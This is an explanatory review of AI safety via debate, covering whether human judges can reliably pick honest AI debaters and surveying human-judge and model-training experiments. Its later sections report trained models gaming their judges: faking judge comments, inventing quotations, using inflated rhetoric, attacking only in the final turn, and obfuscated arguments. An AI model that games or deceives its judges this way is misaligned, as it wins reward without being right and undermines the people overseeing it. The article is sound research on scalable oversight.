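# Are human judges good enough to judge AI debates?

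## The worry of 2018 and the research called for in 2019

Debate is a proposed method for training AI on tasks that people cannot check unaided. Two AI systems argue for answers to a question in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

Debate was meant to get round a limit of human feedback, in which people rate what an AI does. Feedback works as long as the rater can tell good behaviour from bad. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still recognise one, but a person reading a plausible answer may miss a subtle flaw and approve it. A second AI system, rewarded for finding the flaw, could point it out. The method then depends heavily on the person who hears both sides, and the 2018 paper's list of reasons why debate might fail begins with a doubt about that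 person.

### How a debate runs

Both debaters see a question and state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following an instruction such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), so training pushes each debater only to maximise its own chance of winning. Both debaters can be copies of one model that improves by playing against itself, as programs for Go and chess do. After training, a user can take the first answer without running the debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected a model that predicts human verdicts to judge most of the debates. Such a model would learn people's mistakes along with their good sense.

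Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans his way because Bali is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The judge might have felt ready to decide after the second or third statement, but would have lacked an important fact each time.

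A debate about Alaska and Bali follows a single line through the tree of all possible arguments, much as one game of Go follows a single line through all possible games. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the other's weakest point, so the outcome of one line is evidence about the whole tree. For the same reason, a debater can win by refuting just one of the opponent's arguments. Irving and colleagues suspected that judges would find this rule unnatural. After Alice shows that Bob's weaker point is misleading, a judge may still believe his more emotional one.

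Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a debater whose only goal is to win does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. The rules do not require either debater to lie, though in experiments researchers usually assign one side the true answer and the other a false one, to see which wins. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others. It depends on the judge as well as the debaters, because a refutation works only if the judge accepts it.

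### The judge in the theory

The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they take to solve. In this analogy, the judge is a program that can do only quick, simple checks. Alone, it can settle easy problems (the class P). Given a proposed solution, it can settle problems whose solutions are easy to check (NP). Each further round of argument lets it settle harder problems, and a long enough debate between perfect players lets it settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that a computer can solve in a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her figure for at least one of the halves must be false too. Bob names that half, Alice splits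 it again, and they continue until the range holds a single number, which the judge tests. If Bob plays perfectly, the judge can catch any false total just by adding, subtracting and testing that one number. Irving and colleagues offer this strictly as an analogy, and they acknowledge that it simplifies by treating the judge as limited but free of error.

Without that assumption, a single mistake by the judge can make the wrong debater win. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice says 26 and the judge thinks 91 is prime, as many people would (it is 7 times 13). At every step Bob correctly names the half where Alice's count is wrong, the range narrows to 91, and the judge rules for Alice. Irving returned to the assumption in 2025 in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which distinguishes random noise in people's answers from systematic error. Sampling enough answers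 can cancel out random noise, but not systematic error, because people repeatedly err in the same direction.

The only machine experiment of 2018 had the same problem in a mild form. The judge was an image classifier trying to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When the pixels were picked at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater each named a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the pixels, it was right 88.9% of the time, but its remaining mistakes were less scattered. Successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, probably because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so the honest one could not show the blank spot that rules out an 8.

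### "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?"

This question is the title of section 5.1 of the 2018 paper, which gives the first of the paper's reasons to worry. Suppose one debater, Alice, opens with a false statement that the judge already believes, and the other, Bob, has a sound rebuttal. But a debate follows only one line of argument, and Bob's may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Bob then has to convince the judge of those premises first, and the judge may resist his arguments for them too.

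Section 5.1 attributes the problem to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether it is sound. For example, many people would accept the argument that all birds lay eggs, hens lay eggs, and therefore hens are birds. The flaw is obvious if crocodiles replace hens. Belief bias is related to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes, which affects what evidence a person takes in. It is also related to motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. Taken literally, the section's title is about motivated reasoning, but its text is about belief bias, which doesn't require wanting the conclusion to be true, since a judge can stubbornly defend a false belief about physics without having any stake in it.

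OpenAI's announcement of the paper *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes the worry that people may believe what they want to believe, and adds that they may not be clever enough to judge, even after the debaters have narrowed the dispute to the simplest facts. A slow judge may need only more time or simpler statements. Bias is harder to average out, because many judges can share it, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that the biases of human evaluators can lead to systematic errors.

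Irving and colleagues did not think the problem fatal. From the complexity result they inferred that there is some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' own capacity limits what debate can do, and they asked whether people are above it. In case people are not, they offered five remedies:

1. Take a majority vote of several judges picked at random.
2. Find out who judges better, and give those people more weight.
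3. Look for the situations and instructions in which people judge better.
4. Work out which questions people cannot judge with confidence.
5. Teach people to judge, or let them improve with practice.

The inference to a threshold is weaker than it looks, because the theorem concerns a judge who never errs and implies nothing about how debate fares with a judge who sometimes does. The authors also expected strong debaters to learn to influence the judge's belief bias directly, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt if it is easier to amplify.

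Other worries on their list also concern the judge. Suppose the debaters dispute a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is a lemma on page 1,729, and the debate narrows to one inference between terms the judge doesn't understand. A person can sometimes see that a conclusion follows without knowing what the words mean. The authors left open whether people do so reliably, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical, and they expected readers to feel uneasy about it. They were comfortable with debates that end in an honest admission of ignorance, but wrote that a successful lie could be disastrous.

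Each new statement might also swing the judge to the other side, right to the end, so that the verdict depends on where the debate happens to stop. Researchers can at least measure this by asking for the judge's opinion during the debate. The method also trains AI to be convincing, which sounds uncomfortably close to training it to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both act honestly, but saw that this would make things worse, because nobody has an independent measure of honesty to base the reward on, and the two could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false.

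### Experiments without machines

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, published in February 2019, Irving and Askell proposed a research programme on human judges. Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training, was then Irving's colleague at OpenAI.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is biased, but willing to adjust once someone points the bias out, judges better with the debaters' help. So does a judge who can check facts but does not know where to look. A judge with a strong confirmation bias may instead accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear what is wrong with it, and the debater best adapted to such a judge would be malicious. They therefore conjecture that there is a threshold of ability above which debate improves on the judge and below which it magnifies the judge's faults. In a talk in London in 2018, Askell had called this the positive amplification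 threshold, a threshold of "rationality and goodness", and said that it was speculative. In the written version, she and Irving still call the model an intuition and give ways in which it could fail. The region between good and bad judging might be very wide, or the threshold might differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them, in which case there would be no single answer to whether people are good enough.

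"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed testing whether people can judge debates well enough by having people play both the debaters and the judges, since debate in natural language was well beyond the AI systems of the time. Each experiment would ask whether the winning strategy is honest for a given task and judge. If experimenters pick debaters at random, the liars may lose only because they have had no practice at lying, and the result will look like a success for honesty. Debaters therefore have to train against one another, and even then the experimenters cannot be sure that no better lie exists.

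Irving and Askell listed nine requirements for a good test, two of them optional. The experimenters must know the true answer so that they can score the judge. The false answer must be plausible, and the judge must not know the truth beforehand. The debaters must know more than the judge, because otherwise the experimenters could ask the judge directly. There must be no tells, meaning signs of lying in a person's voice, eyes or timing that an AI would not show. Neither debater should be able to write out a full proof within the length limit, and the judge must have some facts to check. The experiment also needs enough questions and people for statistical analysis.

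An informal game played by OpenAI staff shows how easily human liars can spoil a test of debate by giving themselves away. Two people look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it. The judge cannot see the photograph and gets only one true pixel from each player at the end. The honest player won most of the time. But the judge could also have asked each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. That is easy for someone describing a real picture but hard for a human inventing one, though a machine might do it easily.

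Tasks that involve a known bias are one of the two optional items, so an experiment can meet every essential requirement using only questions on which the judge has no opinion, and leave the worry of section 5.1 untested. To study bias, Irving and Askell suggested building on a field experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent around 5,000 résumés to employers. They found that employers replied to identical résumés at different rates depending on whether the name sounded white or African American. A new experiment could add a few steps of debate and see whether judges discriminate less. Nobody knows which applicant deserves the job, but the test only requires agreement that the name should not decide it, and most people would agree with that.

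They had already tried a few expert debates among themselves, and one went wrong. The question was whether P and BPP are probably equal, meaning roughly whether a computer that may toss coins can quickly solve anything that an ordinary one cannot. The debaters could point to short definitions on Wikipedia but to no page that answered the question. To limit unintended clues about who was lying, the layperson in the room said little, and other laypeople judged from the finished transcript. Even the layperson in the room picked the liar, because of a misunderstanding rather than prejudice or a brilliant lie. Irving explained in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019) that he had argued the honest side and set out the question at the start. The judge had slightly misunderstood it and nobody noticed, so the honest side seemed throughout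 to have the harder case.

In a second debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a standard problem in logic, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them picked the honest debater. Irving and Askell published the transcript as an illustration, not as real data. Irving acknowledged in the interview that this fix also has a drawback, because debaters who can see what a judge is thinking can exploit a bias as well as correct a misunderstanding. He still wanted experiments to reveal as much as possible to the debaters, saying that if debate is safe only while the AI knows little about its judge, perhaps nobody should use it.

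The programme comes down to seven questions about judges, here in short form:

1. How well do people judge debates by default?
2. Can researchers tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does skill at judging carry over from one subject to another?
4. Can training make people better judges?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer better?
6. Do restrictions on the debaters, for example to calm factual statements, make debates easier to judge?
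7. How can people work together to judge better?

Much of this list extends the remedies of 2018. The question of whether judging skill carries over is new, and debate can hardly work without a good answer to it. Experimenters can score judges only on questions whose answers they know, but debate is meant to train AI on questions whose answers nobody knows. Trust in a judge's verdict on those questions has to rest on skill shown on other questions.

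OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short notice of the paper, announced plans to hire social scientists to work on this full time. Later that year, an OpenAI team that included Irving ran more debates between people. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that free-form debates did not work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

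The original reason for using human debaters has since disappeared. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave human judges written debates between copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covers debates about COVID-19 before judges with strong prior beliefs. Knowledge of the judges has grown more slowly. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, renew the call for cognitive and social science, arguing that researchers have still barely examined the human judgements that AI training depends on.

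## Experiments in which people judged debates

### Reading questions, 2022 to 2024

After OpenAI's free-form debates proved unreliable, researchers turned to reading comprehension, where the experimenters know the right answer and the judge has little or no chance to look it up. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a long story and asked them to choose between two answers. Workers did better when they also saw short extracts picked to support each answer, but adding a written argument for each answer didn't help further. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the team had each side rebut the other and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per decision. Judges were right 72.2% of the time with arguments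 and rebuttals and 74.8% with only the story and extracts, a difference that chance could explain.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether. Only the debaters could read it, much as a future AI might know more than the people checking it. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, with no opponent. When GPT-4 argued instead, debate had no advantage (78%, against 80% for consultancy), partly because GPT-4 lied so badly that judges usually noticed.

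With better AI debaters, debate again helped judges more than consultancy did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help.

The later experiments differed from the 2022 work in several ways at once. Debates ran for about three rounds instead of one or two turns, and judges could no longer check the story themselves. Letting judges ask questions probably mattered little, since Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy with and without it. Parrish and colleagues mainly tested whether adding arguments to extracts helped judges, while the later teams tested whether adding an opponent to a single unreliable adviser did. Neither later team gave human judges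 the quotations without the arguments, so the quotations may account for much of the success. In both later experiments, software marked which quotations really came from the story. Without that check, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot.

### Judges who already have a view

Questions about an unfamiliar story are a poor test of whether people believe what they want to hear, because judges rarely start out favoring an answer. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Even so, when the team reviewed the roughly two dozen debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict, they found that the dishonest debater had exploited a false intuition of the judge's in 29% of them. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

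Psychologists have much evidence that prior beliefs sway people's judgements. Carro and colleagues cite work published from 1979 to 2026, most recently by Deans-Browne and Singmann. It is still unknown whether an opponent's replies in a debate can overcome this influence.

Rahman and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Each judge said whether a factual claim was true, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy, and answered again. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, with references, and the judges could ask questions. The experiment did not involve a text hidden from the judges. The table gives the share of correct answers before and after the three rounds.

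| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. The paper's abstract gives the improvements as 15.2 and 4.7 points, but these are debate's leads over consultancy, and they differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges better. The sceptics' 4.7-point lead is not statistically significant. A consultant arguing alone could easily mislead mainstream judges. When they began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 39.5% stayed right, against 60.9% of sceptics.

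The experiment also tests the effect of prior belief less well than it appears to, because a judge's general outlook was a poor guide to whether they would get a particular claim right. Sceptics began only about two points less accurate than the others in the debate sessions and four points less in the consultancy sessions. Someone who firmly believes in masks can still misjudge the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Confidence in the particular answer is closer to what Irving and colleagues worried about. Among judges who began with a wrong answer, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence, 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with strong confidence. Consultancy corrected slightly more of the strongly confident judges, 41.9%, though that difference could be due to chance. The confident mistakes may also have been about harder claims,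 which could help explain why debate corrected fewer of them.

Carro and colleagues deliberately included judges with mistaken beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and wrote a true and a false general view of each. About half the judges held the true view (the paper calls them "grounded") and half the false one ("erroneous"). Each judge then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false. The false general view made the false statement seem more plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed will tend to believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

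After choosing, the judge read a debate about the two statements, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and then chose again. The debaters did not know what the judge believed. Each participant judged only one debate, whereas Rahman and colleagues' 68 judges completed 896 sessions in total and could learn from one session to the next.

Before the debate, 41.3% of single judges chose the true statement, and afterwards 57.6% did. Among judges who heard a consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The starting figures are low because the researchers deliberately included as many people with the false view as with the true one, so these figures do not show how often people are wrong about such topics in general.

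The debate group also happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, which left it more room to improve. It finished nine points above, a gap about half as large as the difference between the two groups' changes. The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce a nine-point gap between groups that small. The rise within the debate group is firmer evidence, because it remained significant after the team corrected for the number of tests they ran.

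Even after the debate, judges were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Khan and colleagues reported a much higher accuracy of 88%. Prior belief may explain part of the difference, but Carro's judges also had no verified quotations to settle a dispute. The debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges, and the gap between debaters and judges was in general ability and knowledge.

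To test whether a debate changed judges' general view or only their answer to one question, another group read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. These judges went from 50.6% to 58.4% correct. Carro and colleagues take the similar final scores of the two debate groups as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the uncertainty in the comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

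### Rhetoric

A debater can also appeal to habits of judgement unrelated to the subject. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested four such appeals in debates about detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both AIs had the full story and had to stick to its facts. Each participant judged one six-turn debate without having read the story.

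The researchers began with an ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to use one of these manipulations:

- Anchoring exploits people's tendency to cling to whatever they heard first.
- Fallacies, such as a false choice between two options, work if the judge overlooks the flaw in the reasoning.
- Jargon makes an argument sound more expert without adding anything to it.
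- Verbosity relies on people mistaking length for quality.

The researchers applied each manipulation to the side accusing the culprit in some versions and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. This let them separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

The 369 participants chose a side about 17 percentage points more often when it used a manipulation than when its opponent did. Half that difference, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), is the estimated shift in verdicts towards the side using the manipulation. The estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was significant on its own. The experiment planned for only about 80 judges per manipulation, too few to measure an effect of this size reliably. It therefore gives good evidence that the manipulations worked as a group, but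 almost no evidence about which worked best.

Whether this compromises debate, as the title says, depends on how the debates were selected. Liu and colleagues first tested them on six language models. They kept a manipulated version only if at least one model shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away, and otherwise generated a new one. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model, and ordinary wordy or jargon-filled arguments might have less effect. The screening is defensible if the aim is to imitate a debater that has learned what works. A debater with more practice, or with knowledge of the particular judge, might have a larger effect.

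The researchers' more important choice was to rewrite one side's turns and leave the other side's unchanged. The opponent's rebuttal still answered the original argument, so it could not point out the new fallacy or translate the jargon. Debate relies on that kind of reply. Also, only one side ever used a manipulation, whereas two debaters trained in the same way would presumably both learn it. The experiment shows that unanswered rhetoric sways people who have heard both sides, but not whether it would still sway them after a reply, or whether it helps liars more than honest debaters.

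There is weak evidence that a reply might help. The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. The paper also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story used only one order, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may only mean that two of the mysteries were easier to solve.

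### Judges who know that the model is usually right

The consultant in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it does no better than chance. Real systems choose their own answers and are often right. A judge who knows this has a reason to defer to the model, and it is hard to be more accurate by weighing the arguments than by deferring. Recchia and colleagues studied judges in this position.

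In the first study, 192 people each answered four hard questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, which they were told was usually but not always right. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. Half the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. This was close to a one-turn debate, but neither argument was a reply to the other.

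Participants improved after talking to the model, but only to 71% correct, below the 75% the model achieved alone. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% and the rest 69%, but the arguments made no significant difference to how much people improved. Participants who had read both arguments were less inclined to follow the model, and they were clearly more accurate than the rest on the questions it had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of those questions, so it needs repeating, but it concerns the cases where oversight matters most. When a model is right three times in four, a method can help people catch more of its errors and still bring little overall gain, because errors are a minority and any added doubt about the model's correct answers lowers accuracy.

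The first study also tested whether money helps. Half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus, and this made no difference to their accuracy or their trust in the model. They would earn it only if another AI, imitating their way of questioning the model, became at least ten percentage points more accurate on a different set of questions, which nobody's method achieved. Because the bonus did not reward right answers, the result is weak evidence about whether paying judges to be accurate would make them more careful.

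A second study came closer to testing that, though it had no debate. In it, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, again right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes on each question checking the answer online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions for what to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. On average, people in both groups became more confident in the model's answer as they searched, even when it was wrong. This also happened among the later participants, who earned $15 for each correct answer.

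Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, saying that people who expected the model to be right took any support for its claims as support for its conclusion. Misleading search results could have had a similar effect. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Reading the model's answer therefore brought no visible benefit, although ten people are too few for a firm comparison. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues say that they found no overall gain, but that this result applies only to the simple methods and settings they tested.

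Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both the people and the model working separately. The reanalysis raises doubt about the obvious explanation, that people caught the model's errors by questioning it. On factual questions, people who ended up right had exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who ended up wrong, an average of 4.5 against 5.6. A second set of data showed a larger difference, 3.6 against 5.8. There was no such difference on reading questions.

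Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. Harder questions could also produce both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the link between the two does not prove this explanation. If it is right, though, people and the model did well together on the factual questions because each could answer some that the other could not, and little of their success came from people judging the model's arguments. That advantage shrinks as models become able to answer more of the questions people can.

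## What happens when debaters learn a judge's weaknesses

Most of the experiments with human judges measured how often the judge reached the right verdict. In 2019 Irving and Askell had asked a stricter question, whether the winning strategy is honest, and high average accuracy does not answer it. If judges are right 88% of the time, a debater in training can still earn rewards in the other 12% of debates, and training makes whatever worked there more common. None of the AI debaters in those experiments had trained against the people who judged them. Carro and colleagues told their debaters to combine logic with persuasive rhetoric and to treat winning as the main goal, but the debaters could not learn from the verdicts.

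### Rare errors within reach

Suppose a judge would get 1% of all possible questions wrong, and a debater can steer the debate to any of 1,000 questions. On average, the judge would get ten of those wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is above 99.99% (1 − 0.99^1000). Real errors also come in clusters, so a debater might have none within reach, or hundreds. The debater still has to find an error, but training is an effective way to search for one, because the debater tries many lines of argument and repeats those that win.

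The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are systematic. If the judge erred at random 1% of the time on every question, debaters would gain nothing by steering the debate toward particular questions, and a majority of three independent answers would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. When most people share a mistake, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If 60% of people would get a question wrong, a majority of 101 people picked at random will get it wrong about 98% of the time.

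Training can find such errors without any intent to deceive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that when AI systems learn from human approval, the remaining mistakes are mainly the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They write about AI that does safety research, where people may discover a wrong conclusion only after someone has relied on it.

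Human debaters have found similar weaknesses in judges. In the debates between people that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described in 2020, practised debaters could win dishonestly with ambiguous wording, or with a long argument whose flaw was hard to find. Such an argument, called an obfuscated argument, can defeat even a careful judge, because the honest debater knows that something is wrong but cannot say which step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) presents a form of debate designed to deal with this problem, but a judge can still look at the right step and get it wrong.

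### A protocol that allows for human error

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues outlined one for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They argue that debate rewards the right behaviour if three further conditions hold: training explores enough of the possible strategies, someone solves the problem of obfuscated arguments, and the human input is good. Systematic errors by the judge violate the last condition. A debater that finds these errors is then rewarded for exploiting them, and better exploration makes it more likely to find them.

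In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, UK AISI calls such error a weak point of debate and proposes a partial remedy. The proposal treats the person as an oracle, H, which takes a question and returns an answer, with some randomness. A debate is a shortcut through a much larger computation that would ask H a vast number of simple questions. The usual theory needs that whole computation to come out right despite H's errors. The proposal assumes only that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. It then changes the rules:

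1. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob argues that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a set of questions on which he may overrule H. The set can contain at most a fraction ε of all questions.
3. If the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob can replace H's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. In the earlier example of counting primes, let the questions be whether each number from 1 to 100 is prime, and let ε be 1%, so that Bob can overrule one answer. If Alice falsely says there are 26 primes and the judge wrongly thinks 91 is prime, Bob corrects that answer and wins. But if Alice truthfully says 25, Bob can declare that 90 is prime, steer the debate to that answer and win. A count depends on every answer, so it cannot survive a change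 to any of them. The rule protects the judge from false claims that rest on human error, but it also rejects true claims that lack independent support.

The fraction ε also depends on which set of questions it is measured over. UK AISI distinguishes the questions people normally face from those that trained debaters steer towards. A judge who errs on 1% of ordinary questions may err on most of the strange ones that debates reach, in which case the assumption fails for the questions the judge has to answer. Researchers can observe which questions debaters reach, but they would still have to assume how often people answer them correctly.

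In practice, Bob's list of questions would also be far too long to write down. UK AISI suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate starts. Whenever a question comes up, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether Bob may overrule the answer, and checking a random sample of questions shows whether Cliff allows this too often. Cliff would have to work out a lot in advance, and UK AISI does not yet know how to avoid that.

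A reader of the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε on questions with no known answers. One response is to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that take more time. This helps only if extra effort brings people closer to the truth and researchers know which questions to sample. Another response is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lower it slightly. This sets ε by what developers can tolerate, and the person who replied conceded that it "isn't amazing".

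The same reader doubted that many claims would survive. Suppose the question is whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and H can answer this for any program. Only a tiny share of H's possible answers bear on this program, so Bob could overrule all of those answers, leaving Alice with only what she can prove without H. The prime example fails for the same reason, so the method seems best suited to claims with many separate lines of support.

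### Training against model judges

Training debaters takes far more verdicts than people can easily supply, so researchers have mostly used language models as judges instead. The results apply to human judges only to the extent that the models and people make similar mistakes.

A model trained without an opponent can quickly learn to satisfy a flawed judge without getting better at the task. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics in 12 pairings with different judges. "Judge hacking" means winning approval by exploiting a judge's errors instead of being right. Judges accepted more answers as training went on, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points. In one pairing, the judge came to accept nearly every answer while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Better judges were generally fooled less, though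 even one of the best accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an opponent prevents this. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used RLAIF, which is training on feedback from an AI. They trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. One copy of the trained model, Alice, wrote a solution, and in the debate version another copy, Bob, criticised it. The judge then said whether Alice's final answer was correct. The researchers had the true answers but did not use them in training.

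When Alice trained alone, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's own, and late in training she did so almost every time. With Bob as a critic, her accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and then held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. The steadiness matters more than the two-point gain from adding Bob, because when questions have no known answers, nobody can see when to stop training.

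Bob learned to hack the judge too. In early runs he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. The team had to limit him to 150 words, and even then he used bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws. Telling him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because he was rewarded only when the judge rejected Alice. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrain the debaters.

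In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their shorter account of the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend tolerating some of this because users would receive only Alice's first answer. Bob can therefore argue as hard as possible whatever the facts, like a defence lawyer. They accept that a word limit may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. Another of the team's experiments gives more reason for concern, because debate needs a debater who knows the truth to be able to convey it. A copy of Bob trained on the true answers learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly.

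Judge hacking may also generalize more easily than skill. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the rewards from a model judge carried over to new problems better than the rewards from checking true answers did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. The steering calculation treated errors as isolated points that a debater must find one at a time, but a debater could exploit a judge's weakness for long or emphatic arguments in almost every debate.

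Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results with other models in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. The first debater's solutions became more accurate during training, and with the weaker of two judges they improved more than in consultancy. But in the longer debates, that judge began rejecting far more correct solutions. The critic had learned to argue against every solution, sometimes calling it correct at first and attacking it only in the last turn, when the first debater could not reply. The first debater could still gain by giving its best answer, even though it usually lost.

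Training therefore succeeded even though the judging was poor. A developer who only wants better answers might accept a judge that is too harsh, but a person relying on a debate's verdict could not. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which reward the critic only when the judge rejects an answer and give it the last word. They suggest penalising false criticisms or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously. Their comparison rests on one training run per condition, and they put more work into the instructions for debate than for consultancy.

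Letting a debater reply helped in one of Kenton's experiments. The team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob then invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the judge did better, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she had reached under the normal judge without a reply. This is relevant to the human experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which nobody could answer the manipulative rhetoric. With Kenton's normal judge, though, letting Alice reply did not help further.

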